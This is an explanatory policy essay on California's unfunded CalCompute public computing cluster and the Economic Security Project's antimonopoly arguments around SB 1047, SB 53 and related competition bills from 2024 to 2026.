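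The state budget included no money for CalCompute after the May 2026 revision, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). Daniel Romo, who directs what is now called the CalCompute Consortium, told StateScoop that an independent community group already working with GovOps then decided to form the consortium itself. "GovOps gave us their blessing and we moved forward," he said.

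That group is almost certainly the UC CalCompute Coalition, a network of University of California students, alumni and faculty, because the coalition and the consortium share a website. A page on that site, *What Is CalCompute?*, lists the bill's three sponsors, ESP, Encode and Secure AI, as partners, which connects them to the group that took over the planning. It also lists TechEquity, a group that works on fairness in the technology economy. The same page states that CalCompute "cannot move forward without a legislative appropriation". ESP's 2025 announcement does not mention this condition.

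Romo's consortium has a similar name to the statutory one and would do some of the same work, but its legal standing is different. It includes researchers from seven California universities and other organisations such as Empire AI, New York's public computing initiative. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee did not choose its members, so it lacks the guaranteed seats for labour and public interest groups. It plans to publish a report by 1 January 2027 on the state's computing resources, its workforce programmes and ways to widen access. That report would cover part of what is described in the statute and could be useful to legislators, but it would not be the official report. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in a public register of agency reports, still listed 1 January 2027 as GovOps's deadline, but GovOps has no legal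 duty to meet it without an appropriation.

In June 2026, the month after the budget revision, Newsom announced a contract that gave state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. An AI assistant for officials and a computing cluster for researchers serve different needs, but the contract shows that the state was willing to spend money on AI while CalCompute remained unfunded.

GovOps's November paper gave the project a new justification. According to StateScoop, GovOps recommended establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource that independent researchers could use to test advanced models, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. In 2024, ESCAA and Wiener had mainly promoted CalCompute as a way to widen access to computing power. Romo supported the recommendation but called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of the consortium's goal of giving communities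 some control over the technology.

GovOps also proposed funding the cluster through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. A compulsory charge would give companies less influence than voluntary donations, and the project would depend less on the yearly budget. But the verification system hardly exists yet. GovOps has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for would-be verifiers, and developers would not have to use a verifier unless the Legislature made verification mandatory. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted that the paper leaves the Legislature to decide who pays the verifiers and who selects them. The surcharge is therefore unlikely to raise much money soon, and CalCompute will probably need an ordinary appropriation first.

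## The leaders' case for regulating AI, 2024 to 2026

The Economic Security Project (ESP) had settled most of its position on AI before California had a frontier AI bill. In October 2023, Chris Hughes discussed AI with Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, before an audience that included Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to ESP's *Antimonopoly in the Age of AI* (2023), Hughes and Sitaraman wanted to stop any one company from controlling several stages of AI production, from chips to apps. They also wanted platforms to treat all providers alike, and they raised the idea of a public option. ESP's account of the evening does not mention safety testing, which its leaders added to their argument later.

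### From the data centre to the public option

The leaders' argument begins with the concentrated ownership of computing hardware. In February 2024, when SB 1047 was new, Teri Olle said that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market. In a January 2025 guest column for CalMatters, *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025), Natalie Foster urged legislators to preserve CalCompute after the veto of SB 1047. She blamed Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) had in its letter on the bill, and called compute "the highway system of the AI revolution".

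The UC CalCompute Coalition quotes that line in *What Is CalCompute?* and adds that the three companies control two-thirds of the global cloud market. That figure covers all cloud services, including ordinary web hosting, so it is only a rough guide to their share of AI compute. Foster's list leaves out Nvidia, which designs many of the leading chips. CalCompute could free its users from relying on the three cloud companies, but the state would still have to buy chips from Nvidia or one of its few rivals.

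The highway comparison works well for the claim that many other activities depend on compute, but less well for describing what using a public cluster would be like. Most drivers can join a highway without permission, whereas two researchers can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time, so somebody has to decide whose project goes first. The notes to an interview with Olle, Computer Says Maybe's *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, suggest a more modest comparison to a "public library for compute", which fits better because libraries have waiting lists.

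ESP also claims that whoever controls compute decides who can build AI and for what purpose. Foster argued in her column that training costs keep small and medium-sized companies from building it. Becky Chao of ESP had addressed AI's purpose in June 2024, after the group brought together 35 experts, including union representatives, technologists, scholars and funders. Chao (2024) wrote in *Building a New Political Economy for AI* that AI is a means to an end, and that the open question is whose interests it will serve and who gets to decide. She argued that without new policy, companies would go on using other people's data, labour and energy for their shareholders' profit.

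The first half is easier to defend than the second. A university that can't afford the chips can't train a large model, but a company that rents out computing power doesn't normally tell its customers what to build with it. In *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, Chao (2026) argued more specifically that the cloud companies sell AI products of their own, so they compete with some of their customers and could cut them off or give them worse terms. They also invest in AI developers, which ties those developers to them. Chao presented this favouritism as a risk and gave no example of a cloud company treating an AI customer this way. Her closest example was a Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether Microsoft makes Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds.

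The leaders present safety rules as a restraint on these firms. In September 2025, as SB 53 passed the Assembly, Olle argued that innovation and public safety both suffer when a few giants control a market, and that "fair rules of the road" help innovation by giving the public confidence in the technology. The link between safety rules and market power is the weakest step in the argument, because SB 53 regulates companies for training frontier models, not for owning compute. Google does both, but the law covers Amazon and Microsoft only if they train such models themselves, and it covers OpenAI and Anthropic even when they rent their computing power. SB 1047 fitted the argument better because it would have put duties on the owners of large computing clusters, and its early versions would have regulated their prices.

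The last step is to open AI development to everyone else. Foster wanted a publicly funded and run network for researchers, government agencies and entrepreneurs, which would complement private providers and face no pressure to put profit first. She cited the Postal Service and public investment in broadband as precedents. In NationofChange's *California Assembly introduces law to advance safety of artificial intelligence* (2025), Olle compared CalCompute with California's spending on stem cell research and higher education.

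Public ownership does not guarantee that a cluster serves the public, since a government can misuse it too. In the 2024 paper, Chao asked how to balance a larger role for government against its past and potential abuses of power, and admitted that the group had no conclusive answer. Foster did not address this problem in her column, and even counted cloud investment by the United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian state, as part of the "promising momentum" for public computing.

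### Two reasons to support the same clauses

The other sponsors of the two bills started from the fear that an AI model might help to kill large numbers of people. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff included both aims in their summary of SB 1047, saying the bill would set guardrails against "the more catastrophic possibilities" and create a public cluster for "equitable participation" in AI. Achieving one aim would not guarantee the other, since a monopolist could run a safe model and one of many small developers could cause a disaster.

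Still, several clauses served both the safety groups and the Economic Security Project (ESP). An early version of SB 1047 made AI safety research a primary focus of CalCompute, and a July 2025 Assembly analysis of SB 53 said the cluster would support "AI research and safety testing". Outside researchers with enough computing power could check companies' claims about their models, which mattered to the safety groups, and would no longer need a large company's permission to work, which mattered to ESP.

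Whistleblower protection had a similar double appeal. One question in Chao's 2024 paper was how to support AI workers who report their employers or organise against harmful uses of the technology. SB 53's protections suit the safety groups but do much less for an employee who objects to, say, software that pushes down nurses' pay.

The two camps would also judge success differently. If no frontier model causes a catastrophe over the next decade, the safety groups will have what they wanted, even if the same few companies still own the data centres. ESP could consider that outcome a failure. CalCompute could also help hundreds of new developers, as ESP wants, without making the largest models any safer.

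The aims can conflict in principle, because cheaper access to enough compute would enable more people to train a dangerous model. A regulator worried about catastrophe might prefer to supervise a few developers rather than hundreds. The conflict remains theoretical while public clusters are small. Sarosh Nagar and David Eaves of University College London estimate that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot that gives researchers computing time, has a capacity of 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a single training job using the whole programme would take about ten months to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs are much less efficient, so two years is more plausible.

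Hughes only partly fits on ESP's side of this comparison. In a June 2025 PBS interview, *Chris Hughes* (2025), he said his concern about AI was "primarily around catastrophic risk", including weapons, war and hackers. He praised SB 1047 for requiring companies to test for such risks and then, as he described it, relying on the courts to decide whether they had broken existing laws. His description was slightly inaccurate, since the bill would also have created new duties. He also warned that too much regulation "can be a bad thing".

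Hughes was promoting *Marketcrafters*, and he applied its central idea to AI, that the government should shape the market so that innovation continues. He didn't mention CalCompute in that interview, though Senator Scott Wiener's office would describe it that September as "an industrial policy for AI", which is close to what the book recommends. So Hughes, who chairs ESP's board, gave the safety groups' reason for the 2024 bill, while Foster, Olle and Chao mostly gave the antimonopoly one.

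### Can a state cluster matter?

Critics have rarely answered ESP by name, and the best tests of its argument come from people writing about public computing or AI regulation in general. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) support the basic idea. They argue that governments have good reason to help universities with the cost of chips, because scientific knowledge benefits people who never pay for it and universities can't recover what they spend to produce it. But they find almost all the American programmes too small. NAIRR's capacity equals roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they think is probably too little for the country's researchers alone.

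Foster's leading American example was Empire AI, New York's $400 million university consortium. Chao's 2026 paper cites forecasts of investment to meet AI data centre demand, ranging from more than $600 billion between 2026 and 2030 to as much as $8 trillion. Even at the low end, private companies would spend about 1,500 times as much as Empire AI. Chao used the forecasts to explain rising electricity bills and didn't apply them to CalCompute.

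A cluster on New York's scale therefore couldn't lower the price of cloud computing or break the three companies' hold on the market, although ESP implies these effects when it talks of "disrupting" concentration. It could still make a large difference to a biologist with no compute. Nagar and Eaves suggest that early-stage start-ups may be able to rely on private investors, which weakens Foster's case for serving entrepreneurs but not the case for serving researchers. CalCompute makes most sense as research funding, like the stem cell programme Olle mentioned, because competing with Amazon would take a larger budget than anyone has proposed.

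NAIRR relies partly on computing credits and other resources donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. CalCompute could also come to depend on such donations, as the Future of Life Institute warned in 2024.

The success of DeepSeek's model in early 2025 weakened the claim that three companies can lock everyone else out. Sitaraman, Hughes's partner at the 2023 event, wrote in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had matched or beaten the American giants "with a fraction of the resources". If so, compute was a lower barrier than Foster's column suggested. Efficient training also lets a small public cluster do more, so DeepSeek's success made CalCompute look more useful.

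Chao's 2026 paper addressed a related objection, that AI is already a competitive market. She cited a column by the economist Jason Furman alongside the observation that consumers can choose among many affordable models. She replied that competition among models can be fragile when they all depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services. That is a reasonable warning about the future, though in making it she concedes much of the claim that the market is competitive now. She proposed requiring infrastructure companies to offer equal terms to similar customers, much like the pricing rule that had been removed from SB 1047.

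Alongside the library comparison, the podcast's notes include the blunter question of whether more compute is "really what we want right now". ESP's own work gives some reason to ask. In a 2024 paper, Chao listed the energy use and carbon emissions of large models among AI's harms, and also recommended investing in CalCompute, a public data centre that would itself use electricity. ESP could reply that a small research cluster adds little to the total energy use, but Chao doesn't weigh the cluster's benefits against its energy use in either paper.

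### Rules that favour the largest firms

Opponents of SB 1047 had warned that safety rules would entrench the companies ESP wanted to restrain. Writing safety plans, testing models and paying lawyers costs roughly the same whether a company earns $50 million or $50 billion, so these costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. SB 53 addresses this with its revenue threshold, which spares smaller developers the most demanding duties.

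This removes most of the direct cost, but it does not make the market less concentrated. The law may not restrain the large developers much either, since by Anthropic's account SB 53 required little that the leading companies weren't already doing. It is therefore unlikely to entrench them, but it also won't do much to reduce their power. Olle overstated the law's effect when she presented the safety rules as a check on "tech titans".

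AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley, defended the AI bills against the wider charge that regulation kills innovation. In *California's Proposed Regulation Would Strengthen, Not Harm, AI*, she called the idea that regulation always threatens progress a myth, and pointed to the public sector's crucial support for technology from the first semiconductor companies to the internet. Her history is a better argument for CalCompute than for safety rules, because it shows that public money helped to build those industries, but not how they would have responded to mandatory risk assessments.

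### Catastrophe and present harms

The AI Now Institute, which studies corporate power in AI, has criticised the politics of catastrophic risk from a position close to ESP's. Its co-director Amba Kak helped to plan ESP's 2024 workshop. The institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that existential-risk concerns have often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control and drawn attention away from enforcing existing law. AI Now does not mention ESP in the passage, but complains that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" within fifteen months. The timing suggests that this provision was SB 1047, in which case AI Now considered the bill less important than its sponsors did.

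Foster's column partly supports the criticism. She wrote that coverage of SB 1047 centred on safety and that CalCompute was "hidden in the bill". An antimonopoly group that joins a campaign about preventing catastrophe risks losing sight of its own demands, or at least having others overlook them.

Yet the safety campaigns don't seem to have stopped ESCAA from working on present harms. On 8 April 2025, Olle went to the Capitol for two bills that the group was co-sponsoring. Economic Security California Action (2025) said she would testify for AB 325, on price fixing by algorithm, and that it expected SB 53 to pass its committee the same day on a consent vote, without debate.

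### Prices, platforms and pay

AB 325, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, targeted software that helps competing companies raise prices together. The standard example is RealPage, whose program recommended rents to landlords. Chao wrote in a 2026 paper that landlords used it to coordinate and charged tenants an average of $70 a month more. Price fixing used to require an agreement between people, but Chao warned that learning algorithms can now arrive at high prices without being told to cooperate, which makes the conduct harder to prove. Newsom signed AB 325 in October 2025, days after SB 53.

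Olle made a single case for the two bills, saying that large companies shouldn't have "a stranglehold on AI" or be able to rig prices with secret algorithms. Both bills concern corporate power over a technology, but their remedies have little in common. One offered a public alternative and disclosure rules, while the other tightened the law on collusion.

In the April 2026 paper, Chao returned to ESP's oldest cause by proposing an income floor for workers who lose their jobs to automation, possibly through direct cash transfers. She added that companies shouldn't use such payments to justify replacing people, or as a substitute for giving workers a say in how employers adopt AI. The payments would accompany health coverage that doesn't depend on an employer and improvements to unemployment insurance, which only 26% of unemployed Americans had applied for in 2022. The paper also discussed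 an "AI dividend", modelled on Alaska's annual payments from its oil wealth, to compensate people for the data that trains AI models.

Chao also proposed requiring employers to disclose how they use AI to monitor staff, and regulating the algorithms that set gig workers' pay and schedules. She supported data portability and interoperability rules that would let customers move between providers. For data centres, she suggested separate electricity rates, or a tax on very heavy users, so that households don't pay for new power plants and transmission lines. By her figures, household electricity prices rose 10% between 2022 and 2024, while commercial prices rose 3%. She concedes in a footnote that data centres can lower household bills where the grid has spare capacity, so the right policy will vary from place to place.

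The paper mentions SB 53 only as the law that established CalCompute, and it does not discuss catastrophic risk. Later that month, the Economic Security Project said in *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026) that it would concentrate in the coming months on ideas such as cash for workers between jobs, stronger antitrust law and tax reform. Its examples did not include frontier safety or CalCompute.

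OpenAI had published a policy framework a week before Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) reported on ESP's paper. The framework overlapped with the paper in places, and called for labour rights and a public wealth fund that would give more people a stake in AI's growth. Olle doubted that the company would work for these policies. "We have not so far seen OpenAI do the kinds of things" it was suggesting, she told Politico. The article included no response from OpenAI to her remark. In a separate interview the previous week, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had not named any legislation the company might support.

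Olle's doubt was reasonable but early, because the framework was only days old. Politico also noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that ran advertisements against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a law similar to SB 53. The donations were Brockman's and not company policy, but they don't suggest much enthusiasm for state regulation. However, Altman had funded trials of basic income, ESP's central idea, and so had done more for it than most technology executives.

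### The BASED Act

ESCAA's most ambitious competition bill of 2026 was SB 1074, the Blocking Anticompetitive Self-preferencing by Entrenched Dominant platforms (BASED) Act. Wiener carried it, and ESCAA sponsored it with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had opposed SB 1047. Chao had recommended recruiting founders as allies in a 2024 paper, and they were much easier to recruit for competition law than for safety rules.

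Self-preferencing means using control of a marketplace to favour one's own products. The bill applied to platforms with at least 100 million monthly US users whose owners were worth $1 trillion or more. According to Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026), it would have stopped them from manipulating search results, using sellers' private data to build rival products, or making access to the platform depend on buying other services. The state could have sued, as could injured businesses and consumers.

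Axios reported in *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026) that supporters of the bill connected it to AI by arguing that access to app stores, search and social feeds could decide which AI start-ups survive. A public computing cluster would not solve that problem, because a start-up with plenty of compute still needs to reach customers.

CalChamber said the bill's vague standards would invite costly lawsuits and raise prices. Apple compared it to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which the company blames for weaker products and new privacy risks. Both had an interest in the outcome or represented companies that did. More awkwardly for the sponsors, the state's own law revision commission had studied antitrust reform for several years and chose not to endorse a sweeping ban on self-preferencing, according to Gibson Dunn's *Latest California Antitrust Proposal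 Fails While Others Remain Under Consideration*. Gibson Dunn had testified at the hearing, so it was not neutral either.

On 20 April 2026 the Senate's privacy committee split 3 to 3 on SB 1074, which stopped the bill. "David lost this round to Goliath," Olle said in Economic Security California Action's *Big Tech Influence Prevails Over Innovators, Advocates on Self-Preferencing* (2026). As examples of the cost to consumers, she cited Amazon's pricing rules, Google's flight results and Apple's 30% charge on apps, none of which is specific to AI. Wiener promised to revive the proposal, but it passed neither house in the 2025–2026 session.

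Newsom signed a broader bill that ESCAA also co-sponsored, AB 1776, the COMPETE Act, on 30 September 2026. It extended California's main antitrust law from agreements between companies to the conduct of a single company. For some of its biggest proponents it was "a hollow victory", according to CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026), but the Attorney General and district attorneys can now sue individual companies over anticompetitive conduct. They could, for example, sue a cloud provider that cuts off an AI developer to protect its own product, the danger Chao had described in April.
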